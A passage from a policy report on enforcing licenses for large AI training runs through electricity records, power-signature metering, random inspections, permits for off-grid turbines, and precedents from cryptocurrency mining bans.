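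The bill would also prevent confidentiality agreements from blocking a required disclosure, and a customer could not sue a utility for breaking one to comply. The two federal agencies, or a state that chooses to run the system itself, could ask the utility for the same information and compare it with the operator's report. An operator who negligently failed to report could be fined up to $50,000 a day. The maximum would be $100,000 a day for filing a false report or knowingly failing to report.

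King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the bill names no federal body to collect these fines. It also describes the bill as unlikely to pass before the current Congress ends. Figures for 2027 would not be due until December 31, 2028, so a developer who finished a 90-day run in March 2027 could use the model for 21 months before anyone had to report the electricity it used. The AI Now Institute's *Oversight*, a set of policy recommendations, proposes monthly public reports as a condition of local approval, and monthly reporting would suit a licensing agency much better.

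Senator Richard Durbin has a similar bill that also applies from 25 megawatts. Under it, states would collect the reports and send federal agencies only anonymized, aggregated data, according to PolicyRisk's *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). This would protect trade secrets, but federal officials couldn't use the data to find a particular site.

The table shows how long a training run would take on H100s at a site just large enough to fall under each rule.

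| Record | Smallest site covered | Status | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy report | 500 kW of computing equipment | In force | 19 months | 16 years |
| EIA survey | 1 MW of computing equipment | Proposed | 10 months | 8 years |
| Warner bill | 25 MW | Not passed | 19 days | 190 days |
| PJM registry | 50 MW | In force | 10 days | 95 days |
| NERC standards | 50 MW at 100 kV or above | Submitted to FERC | 10 days | 95 days |

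The 13-megawatt site that could complete a 10^26 training run in a year is large enough for the European report and the EIA survey, but too small for the others.

### Legal limits on collecting the data

EIA has already had to withdraw one survey of this kind. In January 2024 the White House budget office gave it emergency approval for a compulsory survey of power use at 82 cryptocurrency mining companies. The Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, and the mining company Riot Platforms sued in February. A federal judge in Waco quickly issued a temporary restraining order, finding that EIA probably hadn't shown an emergency that would let it skip public comment. In a settlement on March 1, EIA dropped the survey, promised to destroy the answers it had received, and agreed to start again with a normal comment period.

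The miners won on procedure, and the court did not rule that EIA lacks the power to request the data. For the new data center survey, EIA is using the slower procedure and accepting comments until January 26, 2027. A licensing agency that wanted data quickly could face the same problem unless Congress put the reporting requirement in the licensing law and exempted it from the usual procedure.

Privacy law protects homes more than businesses. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), a federal appeals court held that a city utility conducts a search under the Fourth Amendment when it records a home's electricity use every 15 minutes. The court allowed the practice because the city used the data to run its grid rather than to prosecute anyone, but it warned that shorter intervals or easier police access could change the result.

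Sacramento's municipal utility gave police customers' electricity usage data to help them find cannabis growers. According to court filings, its usage threshold in 2023 was 2,800 kilowatt-hours a month, an average of 3.8 kilowatts. In November 2025 a state court ruled that the practice violated a California law on the privacy of customers' usage data.

Data centers and factories have weaker protection. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that federal workplace inspectors need a warrant if the owner turns them away. But inspectors can get one without evidence of a violation if they chose the business under a general plan with neutral criteria. Random selection fits that description well, which matters for Parshall's proposed inspection scheme.

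### Why training shows in the power draw

In each cycle of AI training, the chips draw a lot of power while they compute and less while they exchange results and wait for the network. Because the chips wait for one another, power use rises and falls across thousands of them at once, and the swing is visible in the power draw of the whole building.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a model in which each training cycle of computation and data exchange lasts about a second. Computation fills 55 to 80 percent of the cycle, and power draw drops by about 30 percent during the exchange. These values come from published measurements of chips and data centers.

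When a data center answers users' questions, its power draw can fluctuate as much as it does during training, but without a steady frequency. Requests arrive at random, and the software adds new ones to the batch and removes finished ones at every step.

Ordinary smart-meter data don't contain the pattern. A 15-minute reading averages about 900 cycles into a single number.

### How well a fast meter detects it

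Kimpson and colleagues imagine an inspector who attaches a tamper-evident meter to a data center's power supply to check the operator's claim that it is serving users. They simulated 200 five-minute power recordings in which 90 percent of the power went to a single training run, and 200 in which it went to serving users. In both sets, the remaining 10 percent went to small training and fine-tuning jobs.

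The main difficulty is that the rhythm drifts. One slow or overheated chip delays all the others, sometimes for hours. A test that looked for a fixed frequency found 98 percent of perfectly steady runs, but only 23 percent once the frequency typically wandered by 0.4 cycles per second. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a tone as its pitch changes. It divides the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how strongly each of 23 frequencies stands out in each frame. Then it looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

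score = (sum of the strengths along the path − number of frequency steps the path moves) ÷ number of frames

The strength is the logarithm of the power at that frequency divided by the median power in the frame. Each step of 0.0625 cycles per second subtracts one point from the path's score, so the path can follow a slow drift, but jumping between random peaks adds little to the score. The inspector sets the alarm threshold so that only 1 percent of recordings without a large training run exceed it.

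At that false-alarm rate, the method detected at least 96 percent of the training runs in the simulated data, even with the largest drift tested. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent.

With a 1 percent false-alarm rate for each five-minute window, a data center with no large training run would set off almost three alarms a day, because a day has 288 windows. For longer periods, Kimpson and colleagues combine the evidence from successive windows. They raise an alarm only when the combined evidence reaches a level that such a data center has a 0.1 percent chance of ever reaching, however long the meter runs. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this method produced three false alarms. If 1,400 data centers had such meters, one or two owners would be falsely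 accused, provided that real sites behave like the simulated ones.

They also tested eight ways an operator could disguise the rhythm, most of which hid almost nothing. Making the training schedule irregular worked best, and the strongest version of this hid up to 73 percent of the five-minute windows. The day-long test still caught 87 percent of those runs. More days of metering wouldn't help much with the runs it missed, because in nearly all of them the evidence didn't build up over time.

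An irregular schedule also makes training less efficient. With the schedule that was hardest to detect, a small language model needed 93 percent more computation to reach the same quality. With another schedule it needed 267 percent more, and the test detected every run within six hours. If a large model also needed 93 percent more, the 90-day run on 53 megawatts would need either about 102 megawatts or about 174 days, and the developer would be more likely to exceed a utility's size threshold. But the model in the experiment had only 30 million parameters, and nobody has measured the extra computation at the scale where a license would apply.

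No one has tried the method on a real data center either. Kimpson and colleagues cite an encouraging experiment in which Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe to a chip's supply cables and distinguished training from other work with 97 percent accuracy. But a meter at the building's supply records a much blurrier signal. Kimpson and colleagues also devised the part of the simulation that represents service to users, and they haven't compared it with measurements.

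Some tests on real recordings suggest that false alarms could be a bigger problem than the simulation implies. Parshall added the logged power use of small training jobs to recordings from the electrical networks of Caltech and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. (He says AI wrote the appendices describing this work.) Over 120 hours without a training job, a standard statistical threshold should have raised false alarms in about 0.1 of those hours. It raised them in between 37 and 110, because the background load changes from hour to hour. Thresholds based on each meter's own history did far better, although a few still gave many times the expected number of false alarms.

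The logged jobs also had cycles of 10 to 16 seconds, much slower than the rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues search for. But these jobs used only 8 or 16 chips, and in measurements Parshall cites from a large H100 job, most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. An inspector should probably still search a wider range of frequencies, but would first have to find out how many false alarms that adds.

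Things other than training can produce a similar power cycle. A data center that runs a model through a large batch of test questions repeats similar steps, and the circuits that manage a chip's power can oscillate on their own. Batteries can also hide the cycle of a real training run. Grid operators want data centers to smooth out their load, and batteries that do this well would remove the signal from the building's meter readings. The inspector would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

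Even a correct alarm doesn't prove that a run is unlawful, because the run may be below the threshold and the method doesn't measure its size. The agency would have to check the alarm against its list of licenses, use the site's energy records to see whether a run above the threshold was possible, and then probably inspect the site.

### Training at undeclared sites

Inspectors can use a fast meter only at data centers they know about. A developer could try to avoid having a recognizable data center by spreading the training run over many small sites. Each site would train its own copy of the model and occasionally exchange updates with the others, which requires much less communication than ordinary training.

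Parshall examines how well the electric grid could reveal such sites. He starts with clusters of 16 H100-equivalents, the largest that could go unregistered under a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. With cooling, 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. Finishing a training run of 10^26 FLOP within two years would take about 130 of these clusters at 8-bit precision, or about twice as many at 16-bit. Parshall does not consider off-grid sites that generate their own power.

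A training site with its own meter should be fairly easy to notice because it runs around the clock. About 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average, but most are busy by day and quiet at night. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six averaged more than 90 percent of their peak use in a typical month. A utility could look for such steady use in data from the smart meters it already has.

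Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year from BC Hydro, the provincial utility. Parshall estimates from police records that they had about 4,000 sites, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts. BC Hydro installed smart meters and analyzed their readings for signs of theft. Later it also compared the power going into each feeder, a line that supplies a neighborhood, with the total on the customers' meters along it. A gap larger than normal losses probably meant theft. About 9,100 measuring points covered all of the utility's feeders, and most were devices already on the grid.

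BC Hydro says its smart-meter program cut electricity theft by more than 80 percent. The feeder comparison probably accounts for only a small part of that drop, because theft had been falling since 2012 and the utility didn't start connecting the devices needed for the comparison until October 2014. The comparison also detects only power that nobody pays for, so it would miss a developer who pays the bill.

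BC Hydro had a good reason to look for electricity theft, which cost it about $100 million a year. A utility has no such reason to report a customer who pays on time, unless the law requires it.

### How many inspections it would take

A training site is harder to detect behind the meter of a larger business, such as a factory or a hospital, whose own use masks the extra load. Parshall assumes that a utility would notice a site that used more than a fifth of its host's electricity. To go unnoticed, a 26-kilowatt site would therefore need a host that averages about 130 kilowatts or more, and he estimates that the country has 235,000 such businesses. Electricity records can't narrow the list much further, so inspectors would have to visit some hosts at random.

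They don't need to visit many, because finding one site is enough to expose the run. The chance that all of the sites escape is

(1 − inspections ÷ possible hosts)^(number of sites)

If inspectors visit 1 percent of the hosts, any one site has a 99 percent chance of escaping inspection, but the chance that all 131 escape is 27 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site before the run is finished, inspectors would need to visit 2.3 percent of the hosts, or about 5,300 over two years. That is about 2,650 inspections a year. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, carries out about 30,000 a year.

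This calculation assumes that inspectors know how large the hidden sites are. If they don't, they have to cover every possibility, including small sites inside very large hosts. The last column of the table gives Parshall's figures for that worst case.

| Size of run | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year, site size known | Inspections a year, site size unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,100 | 40,000 |
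| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,650 | 6,750 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 270 | 800 |

Larger runs are easier to find because they need more sites. The 10^25 run needs only 13, so inspectors would have to visit about a fifth of all possible hosts to be reasonably sure of finding one of them. A limit at the European threshold would therefore be much harder to enforce through inspections than one at California's 10^26.

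Using fewer, larger sites doesn't help the developer avoid detection much. A site with 2,048 chips draws 3.3 megawatts, and fewer than a thousand hosts in the country are big enough to hide that draw. One such site could complete a 10^26 training run within two years, but about 330 inspections a year would give a 95 percent chance of finding it.

Some of the other assumptions favor the inspectors. One is that they always find a site when they visit the right host. If they succeed only half the time, the 10^26 run with 16-chip sites takes 5,300 inspections a year instead of 2,650. Another is that utilities notice every site whose load is more than a fifth of its host's. Parshall tried a simple screen that flagged any meter whose monthly use rose by 20 percent and stayed up for six months, and it missed 17 to 26 percent of the sites it should have caught. Including the missed sites nearly doubles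 the number of inspections again, to about 10,000 a year, which is still a third of the number OSHA does. For a 10^25 run with sites of unknown size, a 50 percent success rate alone raises the number to about 97,000.

A 95 percent chance of discovery deters developers only if the penalty is large enough. By Parshall's formula, a developer still comes out ahead on average if the gain from the model is more than 19 times the penalty. A fine of €15 million, the fixed amount in the EU's AI Act, would deter only developers who expect to gain less than €285 million. Prison sentences or the loss of all the chips would presumably be stronger deterrents.

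The developer also has to trust a lot of people. Parshall estimates that each 16-chip site needs about one hands-on repair a year, so 130 sites would keep one or two technicians busy. The hosts, electricians and internet providers might all notice something odd.

The inspections make sense only if the law also covers the chips. If the law merely required a license for large training runs, an inspector who found 16 chips in a factory's back room would have found legal equipment. To show that the chips were part of an unlicensed run, the agency would have to trace the other 130 sites or get records of the computation from someone involved. If every cluster above a certain size had to be registered, as in the draft treaty, the unregistered chips would themselves be a violation. Inspectors would then need a reliable list of registered chips, which electricity records can't supply.

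## Power that needs no new grid permit

A license condition on new grid connections would leave a developer two ways to power an unlicensed run. The developer could generate electricity on site or train in a data center that already has a connection.

### On-site generation

On-site generation for data centers mostly comes from gas turbines, gas engines and fuel cells (devices that turn gas into electricity without burning it). Some sites plan to stay off the grid permanently, but many developers want the equipment to power their sites until the utility can connect them. Thomas reports in *Bypassing the Grid*, a survey by the research firm Cleanview, that getting connected can take seven years in northern Virginia.

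Thomas found 59 American data centers that plan to generate about 90 gigawatts on site, more than a quarter of the country's planned data center capacity. Only about 2 gigawatts were running in mid-2026, and 60 percent of the total existed only as announcements or early plans. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* forecasts 5 to 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027. According to Haubert's *Behind-the-meter generation forecast* (2026), the analytics firm Enverus expects on-site generation to serve 22.5 gigawatts of new data centers from 2026 to 2030, about 36 percent of the capacity added.

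On-site power adds modestly to the cost of a training run. Rabobank's *The sprint* puts it at $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour, against $90 to $95 for grid alternatives. A run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s uses about 115,000 megawatt-hours, so on-site generation would add between $0.6 million and $8.6 million to an electricity bill of roughly $10.5 million. Power is 10 to 15 percent of a data center's total cost, so the high figure would raise the total by about a tenth.

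These prices presumably spread the cost of the equipment over years of use. Rabobank's *The marathon* puts gas engines at about $107 per megawatt-hour at year five, but a developer that scrapped its engines after one 90-day run would pay far more. The extra cost of on-site power matters little if the site keeps earning money. Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* estimates it at 2 to 6 percent of revenue, even when on-site power costs twice as much as grid power.

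Delivery times are a bigger obstacle. Rabobank's figures range from 90 days for fuel cells to between three and seven years for heavy-duty turbines. According to Haubert, engines, fuel cells and smaller turbines take 18 to 24 months to start commercial operation, and a large plant can take up to 80 months. Marshall (2026) reports in *Cost of building US gas plants spikes 66%, report says* that the time needed to bring a gas plant online rose 23 percent between 2023 and 2025, and construction costs rose 66 percent.

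A developer that can rent equipment or buy it secondhand may not have to wait. GE Vernova says it can install its TM2500, a trailer-mounted turbine, in 14 days. The TM2500s that xAI uses in Mississippi generate 22 to 25 megawatts each. Two could power the 90-day run on B200s, which needs 33 megawatts, and three could power the same run on H100s, which needs 53 megawatts.

On-site power also suits training better than it suits serving users. If a turbine fails during training, the developer loses some time and resumes from the last saved copy of the model, as Thomas points out, whereas a chatbot's customers lose service. A developer that only trains models can therefore manage with less backup equipment.

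### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, owns about three-quarters of the on-site capacity that Thomas found running. It began bringing mobile gas generators to Memphis in June 2024, for its Colossus data center, and switched on the first chips by early September. It applied for an air permit the following January. In July 2025 the county health department approved 15 turbines, about a year after the first generators had arrived. The Southern Environmental Law Center alleges that xAI installed at least 35 turbines and other sources of pollution at the Colossus site without the necessary permits, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

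xAI put the power plant for its second data center, Colossus 2, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. An executive emailed the state's environmental regulator about the plan on July 25, 2025, and the regulator replied four days later. It exempted the turbines from permits because they were mobile (mounted on trailers) and temporary (on site for less than 12 months). The first three arrived on August 1, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026). By early January the site had 27, with a total capacity of at least 495 megawatts.

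The NAACP, a civil rights organization with members near the plant, argues that neither exemption holds. Under federal standards, a turbine is stationary unless it propels itself while working, even if it sits on a vehicle. Mississippi's list of exemptions does not include temporary equipment. In its complaint, the NAACP also cites the concrete pads under the turbines as a sign that xAI meant to stay.

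The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ruled in January 2026 that such turbines need permits before they run, and a drone filmed some of them running nearly two weeks later, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. (Earthjustice is one of the groups representing the NAACP.) Mississippi officials were hurrying to approve a permanent plant, and an EPA email from that month mentions a "rush to get this permit finalized" (quoted in Tri-State Defender, 2026). In March the state's permit board voted unanimously to allow 41 permanent turbines, according to Stribling's *Mississippi regulators approve permit for xAI gas turbines in Southaven*. The NAACP and two other groups appealed on April 9 (NAACP, 2026).

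Five days later the NAACP sued over the 27 turbines that had no permit. xAI kept adding turbines and had 57 in Southaven by June, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The Justice Department, Mississippi's governor and a senior Defense Department official all asked the court to dismiss the case. In October xAI told a federal appeals court that the American military "relies on Grok for targeting operations" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting*, 2026).

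Judge Debra Brown let the federal government join the suit but not end it, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). On October 23 the government filed its own complaint, asking her to declare that the suit cannot proceed over its objection. A week later she denied xAI's motion to dismiss. Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026) reported her ruling that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources and that the state regulator's opinion doesn't bind the court. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

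That ruling came 199 days after the NAACP sued. With 495 megawatts, a developer could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run on H100s in about 96 days, so it could have finished two between the suit and the ruling. Mississippi's 12-month exemption for temporary turbines would cover four 90-day runs. A licensing law that relied on air permits would have to drop such exemptions and include a way to stop a site within days.

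The penalties are also small compared with the income. The court can impose up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Thomas estimates that AI data centers earn $10 million to $12 million per megawatt a year, which comes to about $14 million to $16 million a day for 495 megawatts. Even if the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the fine would be about $3.4 million a day.

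The state had exempted the turbines and the federal government sided with xAI, so the case exists only because the Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue. A licensing law could also let citizens sue, but neighbors who can hear and photograph a turbine have no comparable way to find out what a chip is computing.

### Other permits for an off-grid site

An off-grid site usually needs several permits besides the one in dispute in Southaven. The table shows how some of them would apply to a 10^26 FLOP run on H100s lasting either 90 days or a year. The megawatt figures for air permits are based on the NAACP's estimate that the 27 turbines could emit 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or 3.4 tons per megawatt.

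| Permit | When a site needs it | 53 MW, 90 days | 13 MW, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal permit to build a major source of air pollution | 250 tons a year of one pollutant (about 73 MW) | No | No |
| Federal operating permit for air pollution | 100 tons a year of one pollutant (about 29 MW) | Yes | No |
| Federal approval for hazardous air pollutants | 10 tons a year of one, or 25 tons in all (about 260 MW) | No | No |
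| Mississippi air permit | Any stationary source without a listed exemption | Yes | Yes |
| Ohio power plant approval | 50 MW of generation | Yes | No |
| Federal certificate for an interstate gas pipeline | Any new pipeline, with simpler approval for small ones | If it needs one | If it needs one |
| Federal stormwater permit | Construction that disturbs an acre of land | On a new site | On a new site |
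| Georgia water withdrawal permit | More than 100,000 gallons a day | Depends on cooling | Depends on cooling |
| Local building permit | Almost any new building | Yes | Yes |

Spare turbines would push a site toward the higher thresholds, because regulators generally count what the equipment could emit if it ran all year. Thomas reports that Bloom Energy's fuel cells emit about 92 percent less nitrogen oxide than turbines. A developer could install roughly 900 megawatts of them before reaching 250 tons.

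The federal operating permit covers the 53-megawatt site but comes too late to stop the training run, because a new source generally has a year after it starts operating to apply. The permit lasts five years, so the agency could at least ask about training at each renewal.

State air permits would be the best place for a license condition, since they can cover small sites and come before construction. The applications often list the model and capacity of each turbine, which is how Thomas identified much of the equipment in his survey. Many data centers on the grid also need air permits for their backup diesel generators, so the same condition could cover some sites where the utility never asks about a license.

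A gas pipeline is harder to do without at a large site. At typical turbine efficiency, generating 53 megawatts takes about 12 million cubic feet of gas a day, or around 15 tanker trucks of liquefied gas. The 13-megawatt site needs about four trucks a day, which a determined developer could arrange. Gas bills could also replace the missing electricity bills as evidence. A site that bought far less than 1.1 billion cubic feet probably didn't complete a 10^26 run on H100s with turbine power.

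Permits have held up some very large projects. New Mexico blocked a pipeline for Project Jupiter, a data center for OpenAI and Oracle with a planned 2.45-gigawatt power plant. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400-megawatt plant that it needs for most of the computing capacity it promised Microsoft. Both states acted under ordinary energy or environmental rules, without having to consider what the chips would be used for.

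An agency could not add an AI condition to these permits on its own. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a power and gas regulator's duty to serve the "public interest" didn't authorize it to fight job discrimination in general. The Court read that phrase in light of the purposes of the regulator's statute. A pipeline or air regulator that refused a permit over an AI license would probably lose for the same reason.

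A legislature could instead order the agencies to withhold permits until the licensing agency issues a certificate. Pennsylvania already has a milder policy. An August 2026 order by its governor offers favorable permitting and tax treatment to data centers that meet his requirements for responsible development, according to the trade magazine POWER. Developers that don't meet the requirements can still apply for permits.

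### Exemptions for off-grid suppliers

Several states are making off-grid power easier to build. Ohio's House Bill 15, a 2025 law, created a 45-day approval process for on-site generation, with no public notice, hearing or required consultation with local officials. A New Mexico law from the same year lets operators of small private grids bypass the state's renewable energy requirements. In Wyoming, some developers avoid an 18-month state review by building in existing industrial parks.

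Texas has the largest planned capacity, partly because of its gas supply and its deregulated retail market. Thomas suggests that the state's 2025 law on large loads may have encouraged the trend, because it lets the grid operator disconnect sites above 75 megawatts when the grid is under stress. A license condition enforced by disconnection would give developers another reason to leave the grid.

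New Hampshire's House Bill 672, also from 2025, exempts off-grid electricity providers from regulation as public utilities. Senator Tom Cotton's DATA Act, introduced in January 2026, would create a similar federal exemption for suppliers whose systems are not connected to the grid. Both measures affect how a legislature should write a license condition, though neither concerns AI training. A law that forbids "utilities" to energize an unlicensed site might not apply to a company that is not a utility under another law. The prohibition should cover anyone who supplies power to a large computing site, including an owner who supplies its own.

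Federal grid rules will eventually cover some of these sites. FERC's June orders told grid operators to address on-site generation at connected data centers, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*, and an off-grid site has to go through the usual procedure if its owner later seeks a connection. But a site can run for years before then. Meta plans to run a 366-megawatt plant in El Paso entirely off the grid for its first five years, and a developer with that much power could finish a 10^27 FLOP training run on H100s in about 130 days.

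### Data centers that already have a connection

A developer that rents space in an existing data center doesn't need to build a power plant or request a connection. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that American data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, an average of 20 gigawatts. The 53-megawatt run would use about a quarter of 1 percent of that.

Bitcoin mines are attractive sites for AI because they already have large grid connections and their owners can earn more from AI than from mining. Galaxy, an investment company that bought the Helios mine in West Texas in 2022, has leased 800 megawatts of approved power there to CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. Mining chips can't train a model, so the owner has to replace them and install the better cooling and faster networks that AI chips need. A building inspector might notice this work, and a chip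 registry should show the delivery, but the utility may see no increase in the site's peak demand.

Owners are refitting ordinary data centers as well. In *Data Center Complexity Goes Beyond Grid Connectivity* (2026), the law firm BCLP expects many owners to upgrade their halls for serving AI models and general computing. It adds that whether a buyer can take over a grid connection depends on the connection agreement and the network's rules. A utility that must consent to a transfer could ask for a new declaration. But an owner can often avoid a transfer by leasing the hall or selling the company that holds the agreement.

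A switch to training is least visible in a data center that already serves an AI model to users, because the operator only has to change the software. If the owner signed an honest declaration in 2026 that the site would only serve users, the declaration is evidence of its plans at that time but not of whether the site is training a model in 2028.

### Renewals, notices and landlords

The simplest remedy is to make owners renew their declarations periodically. With annual renewal, a 90-day run would have only about a one in four chance of being under way on the renewal date, so the form should ask about the past year as well as the next one. An operator who had trained without a license would then have to confess or lie, though the agency might not see the answer until nine months after the run ended. Quarterly renewal would remove most of that delay. For the roughly 1,400 data centers that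 the federal energy survey is expected to cover, it would mean 5,600 forms a year, which is manageable if software checks most of them.

Requiring a change-of-use notice could alert the agency before a training run begins. Under building law, an owner who turns a warehouse into apartments generally needs a new certificate of occupancy. But a data center that switches from serving users to training stays in the same legal class, so the licensing law would have to define that switch as a change of use.

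The law could require notice before anyone assigns more than a set number of chips to one job for more than a set number of days. Requiring notice whenever a site starts to train would be too broad, because many sites run small training jobs every day. By the earlier conversion, 8,000 H100s running for a year or 32,500 running for 90 days would reach 10^26 FLOP. The trigger for notice should be well below both, so that the agency can punish someone for failing to report a job without first proving that it crossed the compute threshold. Dishonest operators would still not report their jobs, so the rule would mainly help with honest companies whose plans had changed.

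If the law extended landlords' duty to collect tenants' declarations to sites that are already connected, landlords could check on tenants who don't report. They know who pays the rent and how much power each hall draws, and they can deny tenants access. But they usually can't see what the chips are doing, and a landlord who asks too many questions may lose a tenant to a competitor who asks fewer. The law would have to cover all landlords and penalize those who ignore obvious signs, such as a tenant who declares an office backup center and then installs 10,000 H100s.

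The company that rents out the chips knows more, because it can see which customer has reserved them, how many work together and for how long. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report any that train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. A licensing law could extend that duty to domestic customers. At the New Jersey site, a developer provides the building, Nebius provides the chips and Microsoft is the customer. The duty to report large jobs would fit Nebius best there, and the building's owner would only have to name its tenant.

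None of these duties helps much when one company owns the power plant, runs the data center and develops the models. xAI and its subsidiary own the Southaven plant, and xAI uses the power to run a data center for its own models. No landlord or cloud provider there could report a run, and no utility controls the turbines' output. For a site like that, the agency would have to rely on the company's own declarations, permits for the power plant, inspections and records of chip deliveries.

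## What happened when governments refused power to particular uses

Governments have refused electricity to some kinds of computing several times, first to cryptocurrency mining and more recently to data centers. None did so to limit AI training, but their experience shows how quickly a refusal takes effect, who gets around it, and whether the computing stops or just moves elsewhere.

Bitcoin mining is the best-documented case. Miners run specialized computers around the clock to solve numerical puzzles, and whoever solves one first adds a batch of transactions to the currency's ledger and earns new coins. Researchers can estimate the miners' combined speed, called the hashrate, from public data. This lets them tell whether a ban reduced the world's mining or just relocated it, but there is no comparable public total for AI training.

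### China's 2021 ban

On May 21, 2021, a committee of China's State Council, the national cabinet, announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining. *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) describes how the provinces enforced it against mines that were already running. Xinjiang ordered miners at industrial plants to shut down on June 9. On June 12, Yunnan's energy bureau said it would cut off miners' power. On June 18, Sichuan told its electricity companies to find mining projects and stop supplying them immediately.

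*Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022) estimates each country's share of the world's hashrate using data from mining pools, which are groups of miners who share their earnings. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) gives the center's earlier figures.

| Month | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
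| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |

China's share had already fallen by almost 30 percentage points before the ban, so a comparison with 2019 would exaggerate the ban's effect. The share was zero in July and August 2021 but rose to 22.3 percent in September, nearly half its April level. It was still about 14 percent in October 2025, according to the industry tracker Hashrate Index.

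China's reported share of zero is doubtful. The pools that supply the data account for only about a third of the network. They also locate miners by internet address, which a miner can disguise with a virtual private network (VPN). The data show 3 percent of the world's mining in Germany, though the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance knows of no significant mines there. The center also doubts that miners could have rebuilt so much capacity in China in one month. It thinks many never stopped, but used foreign addresses over the summer and went back to Chinese ones once they felt safer.

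Still, a VPN can't change the hashrate of the whole network. George and colleagues found that the total dropped by about as much as China's estimated hashrate before the ban. Most of the Chinese machines probably did shut down in June, even if some soon came back on.

George and colleagues also used electricity data to check the ban's effect, comparing China's four main mining provinces with the rest of the country before and after it. Monthly consumption fell by 1,170 gigawatt-hours, or 5 percent, in the average mining province. The four provinces together saved 4,679 gigawatt-hours a month, equivalent to a steady load of about 6,400 megawatts, or enough to power 120 of the 53-megawatt sites in the earlier example. Consumption didn't fall in Sichuan, perhaps because miners there used small off-grid dams or because the province was slower to enforce the ban.

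Many machines went abroad. Chinese exports of mining equipment to other major mining countries rose 30 percent relative to similar products, mainly because of shipments to the United States. Over the next two years, electricity use in the five main American mining states rose enough to cancel 31 percent of the reduction in China. The increase in American fossil-fuel generation canceled 37 percent of China's reduction. These figures leave out other countries, where George and colleagues found no significant rise in electricity use. But Kazakhstan's share of mining more than doubled between April and August 2021, so the true offset may be larger.

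The network's computing power, or hashrate, hit bottom on June 27, 2021, was close to its earlier level by the end of the year, and set a record in February 2022. An agency trying to prevent the computation would therefore have gained roughly six months. A climate regulator could still call the ban a partial success, since about two-thirds of the electricity savings remained after the computing moved to the United States.

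### Mining limits in British Columbia, New York and Texas

British Columbia refused power only to new cryptocurrency mines. In December 2022 the provincial cabinet ordered the utilities commission to relieve BC Hydro for 18 months of its duty to connect them, while the government studied mining's effect on electricity supplies. BC Hydro supplies about 95 percent of the province's electricity, so a rejected miner couldn't easily go to another supplier. According to the utility, the pending mining requests would have used about 16 million megawatt-hours a year, as much as 1.5 million homes use.

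The order removed two 150-megawatt sites planned by Conifex, a timber company, from the connection queue. Conifex sued, arguing that a utility may not discriminate among customers by how they use electricity. The Court of Appeal for British Columbia dismissed its case in *Conifex Timber Inc. v. British Columbia (Lieutenant Governor in Council)* (2025), holding that the order was within the cabinet's powers.

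The lower-court judge had found that miners' huge, round-the-clock demand set them apart from every other BC Hydro customer, which gave the province a cost-based reason to treat them differently. That reasoning wouldn't support a training license, because licensed and unlicensed runs use the same amount of power. The judge also thought that a complete ban, unlike a pause, would need new legislation. In May 2024 the legislature gave the cabinet explicit power to regulate electricity service for mining, and the cabinet extended the suspension by another 18 months. The province has since amended its regulation, which forbids BC Hydro to supply new mining projects.

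The suspension prevented growth but did not shut down any existing mine. It also did not apply to a third Conifex site, which was further along in the process and would start at 3 megawatts. Manitoba also suspended new mining connections in November 2022. Quebec had done so in 2019, and later replaced its suspension with higher rates and a cap on the power available to miners.

In May 2024 Conifex told BC Hydro that its two blocked sites would serve AI customers instead. It argued that its original requests could go ahead unchanged because the sites would need the same power. The court left that dispute to the utilities commission. An AI developer could similarly describe a training site as a data center for serving users.

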